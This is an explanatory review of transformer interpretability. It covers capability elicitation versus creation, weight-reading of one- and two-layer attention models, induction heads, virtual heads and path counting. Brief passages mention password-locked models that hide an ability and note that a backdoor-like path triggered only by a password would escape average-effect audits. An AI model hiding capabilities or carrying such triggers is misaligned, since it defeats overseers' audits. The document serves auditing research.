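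Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with other auditing methods in a realistic audit, or measure how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor must already suspect a specific one. It also doesn't reveal which prompts trigger the behaviour. For now, a high ratio is best treated as a reason to look for those prompts. The ratio is also evidence about propensity rather than ability, so Qwen's ratio of 0.00 for angry replies doesn't mean that Qwen can't write one.

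### A matter of degree

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) base the distinction on the range of behaviour the original model could practically produce. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within this range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do both.

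They show how much a score can rise when training only makes a rare success common. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best new probability is proportional to

p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and is 10,000 times less likely than a common wrong answer, which earns nothing. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 150, leaving it about 67 times less likely. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, making the correct answer about twice as likely as the wrong one. The score rises sharply, even though the original model would have found the answer given enough attempts.

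Other tasks require a long series of unlikely steps, such as a chain of reasoning or a job involving several tools. Li and Liu argue that if the model never reaches the end, training has to change how it generates its attempts, for example by continuing several unfinished solutions at once or by rewarding partial progress, as in the Manufactoria experiment.

What a model can practically produce depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in 5,000. The same training run could therefore count as creating a capability if the limit is ten attempts, and as eliciting it if the limit is 5,000. Li and Liu accept this, and describe their "accessible range" as a diagnostic tool with no single correct way to measure it.

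Sampling can also give the wrong answer. A tester who only sampled Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked mathematics model would have concluded that training created an ability the researchers knew was already there. EDL would probably have given the right answer, because very few demonstrations were enough to unlock the ability.

The evidence fits a difference of degree better than a sharp division. The share of the performance gap that training closes rises smoothly as more weights are allowed to change, and the length of the program needed to adapt a model ranges from under a kilobyte to gigabytes. The EDL experiments show two distinct patterns, but they compared skills that a model clearly had with skills that it clearly lacked. They would have found a wide difference even if many skills lie in between, such as a method whose every step the model knows but often gets wrong.

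An evaluator can report how much training it took to reach a given score without deciding whether the skill was latent. The number of examples is a poor measure of the amount of training, because examples carry different amounts of information. If a model starts by guessing, 300 yes/no labels can teach it at most about 300 bits. But 300 computer programs of 500 tokens each, at one bit per token, contain 150,000 bits, so they could have taught the model far more of the skill.

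## Reading the weights of a one-layer transformer

Reading a network's weights could reveal skills that nobody has thought to test for, because the weights contain everything the network has learned. Measuring how much training a skill needs, by contrast, requires someone to name the skill first. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues tried to work back from a transformer's weights to the procedure it follows, as a programmer can recover readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped this could eventually give a more systematic way to find safety problems, perhaps even in models that nobody had built yet.

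They began with toy models that had at most two attention layers. Their biggest simplification was to leave out the MLP layers, which hold most of a standard transformer's weights but which they had made little progress in understanding. They also ignored biases, the fixed numbers that a layer adds to its output, because ordinary weights can do the same job if one number in the layer's input vector always equals 1. They set aside layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer, because they could fold its effect into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input.

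### Symbols and the zero-layer model

A typical model in the study had 12 attention heads, a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For a text of n tokens, the quantities are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| t | The text: one column per token, with a 1 in that token's row and 0 elsewhere | 50,000 × n |
| x | The residual stream, one column per position | 768 × n |
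| W_E | The embedding, which turns a token into a vector | 768 × 50,000 |
| W_U | The unembedding, which turns a vector into logits | 50,000 × 768 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | A head's query, key and value weights, which read from the stream | 64 × 768 each |
| W_O | A head's output weights, which write to the stream | 768 × 64 |
| A | A head's attention pattern | n × n |
| T | The logits, one column per position | 50,000 × n |

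The simplest model has no layers at all. It embeds each token and immediately unembeds it:

T = W_U W_E t

The product W_U W_E is a table with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. Nothing moves between positions, so the model can learn only how often each token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It predicts best when the table's entries approximate the logarithms of these frequencies. They can't all match exactly, because the table has 2.5 billion entries and the model has only about 77 million weights to produce them. Despite its name, the unembedding does not reverse the embedding, because the model would then predict that every token is followed by itself.

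### What an attention head computes

An attention head lets the prediction depend on earlier tokens. At each position j, it first computes a value vector, W_V x_j, which compresses the 768 numbers of the stream into 64. At position i, it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors so far, where the weight A_ij is the share of attention that position i pays to position j. Last, it multiplies the average by W_O to get 768 numbers again and adds them to the stream. In one line, the output at position i is

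h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

For all positions at once, Elhage and colleagues write this as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The symbol ⊗, a tensor product, means that A mixes information across positions while W_O W_V acts on the vector at each position separately.

The attention pattern comes from the other two matrices. Each position has a query, W_Q x_i, and a key, W_K x_j, and the score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other:

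A = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row, so each position's attention adds up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Later tokens get no attention, because the model must predict each token from the ones before it.

W_Q and W_K affect the result only through their product, and so do W_O and W_V. Doubling every number in W_Q and halving every number in W_K would change nothing, so a single query weight has no meaning alone. The same is true of individual numbers in the residual stream, since rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would give the same outputs. To interpret the weights, a reader has to multiply matrices together until the rows and columns of the product both correspond to tokens.

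### One term for each path

In the one-layer model, the unembedding acts on the original stream plus the output of every head. Multiplying this out gives a sum:

T = [Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E)] t

The superscript h marks the matrices of head h, and Id is the identity, which leaves information at its original position. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which has the same form as the zero-layer model. Each of the other 12 terms goes through one head.

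The attention pattern also depends on the tokens. Replacing x with W_E t in the formula for A gives

A^h = softmax(t^T W_E^T (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h W_E t)

Each head has two matrices whose rows and columns both correspond to tokens. The QK circuit, W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E, gives the attention score between any current token (the destination) and any earlier token (the source). The OV circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, gives how much a source token, if the head attends to it fully, raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

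The models add positional information only when computing queries and keys, so position affects where a head attends but never enters the residual stream. A few heads depend mainly on position, and one of them attends almost entirely to the current or previous token.

### Freezing the attention pattern

The softmax is the only step in this simplified model that isn't linear. Elhage and colleagues get around it by imagining two runs of the model on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses those recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. The logits in the second run are then a linear function of the tokens, so researchers can calculate each token's contribution separately. If the logit for "mind" is 5.0, for instance, 1.1 might come from the direct path, 2.4 from the word "keep" through one head, and 1.5 from everything else.

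The sum holds only for that text, because changing a word may change the attention patterns. It also explains what a head did with the tokens it attended to, but not why it attended to them. *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, calls the question of why heads attend where they do the core remaining problem in understanding attention. It also reports signs, in an 18-layer model, that this question is linked to what heads do with the tokens, so answering each separately may be less informative in larger models than in toy ones.

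### Reading a three-token rule

Together, the two matrices give rules that involve three tokens. For a source token such as "keep", the QK matrix shows which destination tokens attend to it most, and the OV matrix shows which next tokens' logits it raises most. If "in" is near the top of the first list and "mind" is near the top of the second, the head contains the rule "keep … in → mind". Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because the model can skip any number of tokens between the source and the destination.

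Most heads use much of their capacity for copying. Their OV matrices raise the logit of the source token, and their QK matrices make them attend to that token only from places where it could plausibly come next. One variety of copying arises because the vocabulary can divide the same word in different ways. " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

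Other rules make sense only to someone who knows the subject. "Israel … K → nes" looks like noise unless the reader remembers that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing a puzzling rule into a search engine and looking at the autocomplete results.

Skip-trigrams are a simplification because the attention from each position adds up to 1, so the rules compete. For example, a head that makes related nouns more likely in news articles could also attend strongly to programming keywords and copy nothing from them, which would switch off its noun rules in computer code. Anyone who read only the entries for nouns would miss this.

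Competition also allows a one-layer model to do things that no set of skip-trigrams can. Suppose every text consists of "red" or "blue", then "left" or "right", then a question mark. The correct next token is "yes" after "red left" or "blue right", and "no" otherwise. No single earlier word makes either answer more likely, so adding up the effects of single words doesn't help. Two heads can solve the problem. The first attends to "blue" if it is there and writes nothing; otherwise it raises "yes" for "left" and "no" for "right". The second attends to "red" if it is there and writes nothing; otherwise it does the reverse. The matrices and the softmax together still describe this model exactly, but a list of the matrices' largest entries would not.

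### Why "keep … in mind" produces "keep … in bay"

A head's effect on a possible next token is its attention to the source token multiplied by the OV entry for that source and next token. Because the attention doesn't depend on the next token and the OV entry doesn't depend on the current token, the head takes much less space than a table of every three-token combination, but it can't treat each combination separately.

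Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It pays 60% of its attention to "keep" when the current word is "in", and 50% when it is "at". The OV entries for "keep" are 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The head then makes these changes to the logits:

| Current word | "mind" (OV entry 4) | "bay" (OV entry 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "in" (attention 0.6) | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| "at" (attention 0.5) | +2.0 | +1.5 |

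The head raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" along with the two real phrases. An increase of 1.8 multiplies the odds of "bay" by about six. To get rid of "in bay", the head would have to stop attending from "in" or stop raising "bay", and either change would lose one of the real phrases. Other parts of the model can partly compensate. For example, the direct path could lower "bay" after every "in", but it would do so even where "bay" was correct.

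Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted rules bugs, although they think the tradeoff probably helps the model overall. They chose their published examples partly because they were interesting, but say such bugs are very common in the expanded weights. They did not measure how much the bugs worsen the model's predictions or check whether larger models have them.

Someone testing the model from the outside would probably never try "keep … in bay", because they would naturally choose the two real phrases and see the model pass. The bug is easy to predict from the weights, since any head that has learned two such phrases from one source token must also raise the probability of the crossed versions. But a reader can't learn from the weights alone that "in bay" is a mistake and "in mind" is correct, and has to know English to tell them apart.

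### A test for copying

Going through the largest entries reveals rules one at a time. To find out how common copying was, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues, which a computer can calculate to summarize a whole head. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if multiplying by M only rescales it, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. For an OV circuit, v is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is a form of copying.

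Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and each raises its own logit by 2 and the other's by 1. The matrix of these effects has eigenvalues 3 and 1, both positive. If each token instead raises only the other's logit, by 2, the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a large majority of positive eigenvalues is unlikely to arise by chance.

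The non-zero eigenvalues of a product of two matrices stay the same if the matrices swap places, so a computer can calculate them from a 64 by 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 by 50,000 one.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant extent, and the researchers reached the same conclusion by inspecting the expanded matrices by eye. However, positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token promotes itself. Suppose the first token raises its own logit by 4 and the second's by 3, while the second lowers the first's by 2 and its own by 1. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet the second token makes itself less likely. The eigenvalues always sum to the tokens' total effect on their own logits, here 4 − 1 = 3, so positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies on average.

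The definition of copying is also unsettled. In slightly larger models, some heads carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads seem to copy something, but not individual tokens. Elhage and colleagues considered other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, but were not sure that any was fully reliable.

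The test works because copying has a simple mathematical signature that someone thought to look for. It provides no information about what the other two heads do.

### Whether anyone fully understands the model

Elhage and colleagues write that there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery" in the model, since the equations account for every step from tokens to logits. They compare this to understanding a giant linear regression, or knowing what it means to query a large database. But one expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, which would take 79 years to read at one entry per second without a break, and the 12 heads have 24 matrices of this size.

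The entries are also hard to interpret separately. A head's entry for an expected rule may be zero because another head already implements that rule. QK scores can't be compared across destination tokens, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores in the same row. Adding 10 to every score in one row leaves the attention unchanged.

A complete description therefore gives exact values for narrow effects, such as how much a given head raises "nes" when it attends to "Israel", but has no single entry for a capability like "can write LaTeX". That skill would consist of a great many entries, for backslashes, brackets and command names, and somebody would have to recognise that they belong together. Although an evaluator with the expanded weights has to work out what the entries mean, they are still better off than one who can only run prompts, because a computer can search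 every entry for unusually large values without anyone having to guess the right input.

### Looking for a shorter description

A much shorter description must exist, because the roughly 5 billion entries in a head's two expanded matrices all come from the embedding, the unembedding and fewer than 200,000 weights in the head itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured what a shorter description loses. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A short description of these models is that the QK circuit attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and the OV circuit copies the number that gets the attention.

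The researchers then tried to prove how accurate the models were. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gave an average accuracy of 99.92% and took about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Checking the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path separately took 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. A proof that relied more heavily on the short explanation took 2^21 operations but guaranteed only about 70%.

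The models were as accurate as before. The guarantee fell because the short explanation leaves out small irregularities in the matrices, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. A short explanation can therefore describe the main mechanism correctly and still be too imprecise to rule out many failures, even in a model with a single head.

Attention heads may also be the wrong units for a summary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. The researchers could interpret the roles of many pieces, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Jermyn and colleagues found something similar in their 18-layer model. When they assigned each attention feature to a single head, they usually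 needed two to four times as many active features to match the model equally well. With a separate table for each head, a feature that spans several heads would be spread across several tables.

Researchers have begun using AI models to read the weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that GPT-6 Astra could often tell from the raw weights what a small network had learned to do. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and added stricter controls. One experiment used three small transformers trained to predict text character by character, one on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese written in Roman letters. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding and asked Claude which heads copied and what language each model had learned.

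Claude could run calculations on the weights but could not run the networks. In all 15 attempts it computed the QK and OV products and analysed their spectra, although the prompt did not suggest this. Its answer always included the head that Kundu's measurements had identified as the model's induction head, a kind of copying head that needs more than one layer. It also named some weaker heads that fell below the threshold. On the language question it answered "English" all 15 times, which was correct only for the English model.

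Without the embedding, nobody can build the tables that link a head to particular tokens, so the language question was much harder than the one about copying. It was not impossible, since Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts at a similar test on other networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), however, concludes that the model it tested, which could not run code, mostly combined local arithmetic with prior expectations and did not trace the computation through the network. For now, an AI reader looks most useful for finding mechanisms with a known signature in the weights, such as copying. An evaluator should check its claims about a network's knowledge by running the network.

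## Reading a two-layer transformer: how heads combine into new abilities

In a one-layer transformer, every head works from the token embeddings alone, so its two expanded matrices describe everything it can do. Heads in a second layer read a residual stream that already includes the first-layer heads' outputs. When a later head uses an earlier head's output, Elhage and colleagues call this "composition". Without composition, a two-layer model would be a one-layer model with extra heads.

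### Queries, keys and values

A later head can read an earlier head's output through its query, key, or value weights. In Q-composition, the output changes the later head's query at the current position. In K-composition, it changes the keys at the source positions. Both affect where the later head attends. In V-composition, the output changes the information that the later head copies from the positions it attends to.

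Elhage and colleagues score each kind of composition between an earlier head a and a later head b. In the formulas, W_QK stands for W_Q^T W_K and W_OV for W_O W_V.

| Kind | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | ‖(W_QK^b)^T W_OV^a‖ / (‖W_QK^b‖ × ‖W_OV^a‖) |
| K-composition | ‖W_QK^b W_OV^a‖ / (‖W_QK^b‖ × ‖W_OV^a‖) |
| V-composition | ‖W_OV^b W_OV^a‖ / (‖W_OV^b‖ × ‖W_OV^a‖) |

The double bars mean the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose the stream had only two numbers and the earlier head wrote only to the first. The K-composition score would be 1 if the later head's keys read only the first number and 0 if they read only the second. Two unrelated heads in a stream of 768 numbers would score about 1/√768, or 0.036, by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of random matrices of the same shape.

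The paper's original figure of these scores was wrong. It showed only K-composition, and only between one first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads. Chris Olah, a co-author, later explained that their software had saved time by moving a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can change the norm. The faulty score was high only when the later head's queries also drew on the same part of the stream as the information the earlier head had moved. Induction heads meet that condition, so they stood out, while most other composition was missing. In the corrected figure, the K-composition shown originally is still as important, but two of the second-layer heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

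### An induction head on the sequence 7 3 9 7

Small two-layer models seem to use composition mainly to build induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. For example, in the random sequence 7 3 9 7, where each number is a token, 3 comes next if the sequence is repeating, even though nothing about ordinary text makes 3 likely after 7.

A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token to the current position's residual stream. The stream then carries information about both tokens.

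| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Matches a query for 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | None | No |
| 2 | 3 | Preceded by 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | Preceded by 3 | No |
| 4 | 7 | Preceded by 9 | No |

At position 4, the induction head forms its query from the token 7 and compares it with keys formed from the marks. Only position 2 matches. If a match scores 5 and every other position scores 0, the softmax gives position 2 about 98% of the attention. The stream there still contains the token 3, so the head's OV circuit copies 3 and raises its logit. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

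The match comes from one term in the expansion of the head's attention scores. The query can come from the embedding or from any of the 12 first-layer heads, and so can the key, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms. The one that matters here is

Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W, where W = W_E^T W_QK^b W_OV^a W_E

Id means the query uses the current token at its own position. A^prev is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which moves the key's information forward by one position. W is a table with a row for each current token and a column for each token that could precede the source. The entry in row 7 and column 7 gives the score for position 2. For the head to work with any token, the entries on the table's diagonal must be larger than the rest.

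A copying head in a one-layer model has no such term. Apart from any preference for certain distances, it makes the same prediction after 7 3 9 7 and 7 9 3 7, because both contain the same tokens and end in 7. The induction head predicts 3 after the first and 9 after the second. A one-layer head could learn to copy the token two places back, but this would give the right answer only when the current token had also appeared exactly three places back.

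*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be far larger than a two-layer one to solve the induction heads task on long texts. Size here means the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of numerical precision. A one-layer solution must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, while a two-layer solution needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the length.

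In the proof, a text consists of k pairs of symbols followed by a question mark. Alice knows the second symbol of every pair, each of which is 0 or 1. Bob knows which pair begins with a question mark and wants that pair's second symbol, which is what an induction head would predict. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the text, so Alice can add up her symbols' contributions to each average and send Bob the totals. The length of her message depends on the size of the model and not on k. But Bob might want any of the k symbols, so Alice must send at least k bits, and the model must be large enough for her message to be that long.

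The bound is of little use at 2,048 tokens, the longest text that Elhage and colleagues' models accepted, because a single layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers already has a size of about 147,000. Experiments provide better evidence at that length. Sanford and colleagues cite work by Bietti and others, who found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers.

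Other models can produce the same behaviour through Q-composition, which is possible when the stream contains information about position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes an induction head built this way. A first-layer head finds the earlier 7 and writes its position into the stream at the current token. The later head uses this in its query to attend to the position just after the earlier 7. Someone who searched such a model only for K-composition could miss its ability to continue a repeated sequence.

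### Testing the account

Elhage and colleagues examined their candidate heads on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, in which names such as "Dursley" recur and are split into several tokens. The heads often attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence. Because one well-known paragraph is weak evidence, the researchers then drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The heads showed the same pattern, even though learned statistics about which words follow which are no help with random tokens.

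The weights provide a separate check on this account. If it is right, W must match each token with itself, and the OV circuit must copy each token to itself. The eigenvalue test for copying can detect both properties. When the researchers plotted every head by how positive its eigenvalues were in the two circuits, all the induction heads fell in the corner where both sets were strongly positive.

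The researchers had picked out these heads for their high K-composition scores, so they considered whether this was circular. The score measures only the size of a product of matrices, so reversing the sign of every entry in W would leave it unchanged but make every positive eigenvalue negative. The faulty version of the score also ignored signs, so the bug does not undermine the argument.

If the ability depends on both heads, they should also develop together. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial copying task formed previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second at the same time, around training step 200, just as the loss dropped. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), K-composition scores rose during training between the heads that would become previous-token heads and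 those that would become induction heads, while the latter's scores with other first-layer heads fell.

As expected, removing the first-layer head damages the ability. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. These models had both a previous-token head and a next-token head. Removing either one reduced the induction score much more than removing any other first-layer head, and shifted the prediction towards the answer that the remaining head supported.

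### How much the simple account explains

These results support the two-step mechanism, but they don't show whether it accounts for all of the heads' contribution. An Alignment Forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested this in another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. Causal scrubbing replaces each input that should be irrelevant under the proposed explanation with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the explanation is complete, the model should predict as well as before.

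The researchers tested the model on texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the outputs of its two induction heads with outputs from unrelated texts. They then measured how much of the 0.053 difference each explanation recovered, first for the queries, keys and values separately and then for all three together.

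| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: queries and values from the token alone, keys from the previous-token head alone | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also counts the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
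| Also allows for three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also allows for some irregular attention by the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Much of the shortfall came from the queries. Other first-layer heads change how the residual stream represents the current token, and the induction heads had learned to use the changed representation. The induction heads may also respond more strongly when two or more tokens in a row match, which would explain why a window of three tokens helped. The previous-token head also didn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for instance, it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I".

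*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the two-head circuit as sufficient for induction in the small model. This is a fair description of how the behaviour can arise, but it leaves out most of the measured benefit when used to explain how well a particular trained model performs. Someone who finds the circuit in a model's weights can be fairly confident that the model continues repeated sequences, but much less confident about how often it will succeed.

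### An ability that neither head has alone

The previous-token head only records which token came before each token, so it cannot predict the next token by itself. Without those records, the second-layer induction head cannot find the token that followed the earlier 7. An evaluator who listed each head's abilities separately would therefore miss the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The attention patterns could also mislead the evaluator, because they show the induction head attending from the last 7 to the 3 but not that it does so because a 7 comes before the 3.

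An induction head combines far simpler parts than GPT-4 did on Skill-Mix, but researchers can see how it combines them. Training on ordinary text produced a general rule for matching a token with itself, and the rule also applies to random text. If the diagonal entry of W for a rare token is large, the head should be able to match that token even in sequences nobody has written. An evaluator can predict this from the weights before running any tests.

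Elhage and colleagues had seen what the heads did before they checked the eigenvalues, so they knew which pattern to look for. Their discovery was therefore not a blind prediction of this kind. To find an unfamiliar ability from the matrices, someone would have to multiply them out for many pairs of heads and recognise a useful procedure in the result.

Large weights can also suggest behaviour that never occurs. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer and 2.9 million weights. They calculated about 331 million "virtual weights", the direct connections between its tokens, positions, internal features and logits. The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" raised the logit of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. All these connections share a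 stream of 256 numbers, so some interfere with each other. Other paths usually outweigh the connection from "IN" to "utions", so it has little effect on the output.

A reader who trusted the largest weight would therefore have predicted nonsense. The eigenvalue test is less sensitive to a few stray entries because it summarises a whole matrix. Even so, an evaluator should run the model to confirm any capability found this way.

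### Virtual attention heads

Q- and K-composition change where a later head attends, while V-composition produces something closer to an additional head. Multiplying out the layers of a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer gives one direct path to the logits, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 paths through one head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call each of these last combinations a virtual attention head. For first-layer head a and second-layer head b, the virtual head's attention pattern is the product A^b A^a, and its OV matrix is W_OV^b W_OV^a.

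Suppose two heads each pay 90% of their attention to the previous token and 10% to the current one. Together they form a virtual head that pays 81% of its attention to the token two places back, 18% to the previous token and 1% to the current one. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attended to the previous token but none that attended two places back, and they suggest that virtual heads may do this instead. Similarly, a head that finds the previous clause could combine with one that finds the subject of a clause to locate the previous clause's subject. Virtual heads might also suit small tasks that don't need a whole ordinary head, such as carrying forward the tense of a passage.

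In the two-layer model they analysed, the V-composition scores were low. A large number of weak virtual heads could still matter in total, so the researchers measured their combined effect. They could not simply switch the virtual heads off, because a virtual head exists only in the expanded equations and uses the same weights as the ordinary heads. Instead they ran the model several times on the same text:

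1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. All the heads now read only the embeddings, and the loss reflects the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. The loss now reflects the direct path and the paths through one head.
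4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. These include the effect of first-layer heads on the values of second-layer heads, so the loss now also reflects the paths through two heads.

For example, if the losses in steps 2, 3 and 4 were 7.0, 4.5 and 4.4, the single-head paths would have reduced the loss by 2.5 and the virtual heads by 0.1. In a deeper model, each further run would add paths through one more head.

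Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads had a fairly small effect on the loss. Among the single-head paths, those through the second layer were the most worth studying. However, the fixed attention patterns already include the effects of Q- and K-composition. The previous-token head could therefore look almost useless by this measure, even though the induction heads need it to attend to the right tokens.

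### Counting the paths in a large model

The number of combinations grows quickly with depth. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers has 96 heads, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, give a formula for the number of paths through exactly l heads in a model with L layers of H heads:

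number of paths = C(L, l) × H^l

C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose which l layers the path uses, and H^l is the number of ways to choose a head in each.

| Heads on the path | Number of paths in a model of GPT-3's shape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,216 |
| 2 | About 42 million |
| 3 | About 126 billion |
| Any number from 0 to 96 | 97^96, or about 10^191 |

The total is 97^96 because a path can go through any one of 96 heads at each layer or skip the layer. At one per second, it would take about 16 months to examine every pair of heads and about 4,000 years to examine every triple. Nearly three-quarters of all paths go through a head in at least 95 of the 96 layers.

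Even this count covers only the paths by which values reach the output when the attention patterns are known. Each pattern has its own expansion, with separate paths for the queries and the keys. The count also leaves out the MLP layers, which can't be expanded in the same way because their units are nonlinear.

### Whether most paths matter

Someone reading the weights could ignore nearly all of these paths if they had no real effect. The virtual heads contribute little in the two-layer model, which is some evidence that this is the case. Dong and colleagues give a reason to expect the same in deeper models. Every attention head averages over tokens, and repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike. They proved that in a network made only of attention layers, with no residual stream to carry information past them, the differences between positions vanish extremely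 fast as depth increases.

They also tested paths of different lengths in six-layer networks with two or three heads per layer. After ordinary training, they randomly sampled paths through a given number of heads and computed the answer from those paths alone. Single-head paths reached more than 80% accuracy on memorised labels, 60% on sorting letters and 65% on a geometry task. Long paths did little better than guessing. However, the networks were tiny, and the test could miss long paths that are useful only in combination with paths of other lengths.

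*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the layers mainly refined the next-token prediction. Skipping one of these layers could change that prediction considerably but had little effect on predictions for later tokens. These layers also did not seem to build much on each other's results, which fits the idea that long chains of computation are uncommon.

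Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised their model's loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, in a model with only one layer. They suspect that better units than tokens and features would give a shorter description, though nobody has yet found any for this model.

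Even if only one in a million of the three-head paths in a model of GPT-3's size had a real effect, about 126,000 would remain to be understood. A path that is unimportant on average can also still matter on particular inputs. If a path mattered only after a particular password, any procedure that ranked paths by average effect would place it among the first to discard.

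## How far circuit analysis reaches in large models

Understanding a large model requires examining more than its attention heads. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues called the omission of MLP layers "a major weakness" of their work. In a standard transformer with a 768-dimensional residual stream, each attention layer has about 2.4 million weights and each MLP layer about 4.7 million, so MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the weights outside the embedding and unembedding. The 2021 methods can explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads read information that MLP layers have written to the residual stream.

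Part of the analysis of the two-layer model carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues found that large models also form many induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads in the same way. Ordinary transformers contain other circuits that use only attention heads and the embeddings.

### Learning from examples

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. In-context learning is a much broader skill, in which a model given a few solved examples in its prompt can often do a new task with no change to its weights. Olsson and others at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in this, in large models as well as small ones. Analysing the weights was much more complicated in large models with MLP layers, so they identified induction heads by testing whether a head continued repeated sequences. These heads formed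 early in training, just as the models suddenly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing heads also gave the researchers causal evidence in small attention-only models, but the evidence for larger models was mostly that the two changes coincided.

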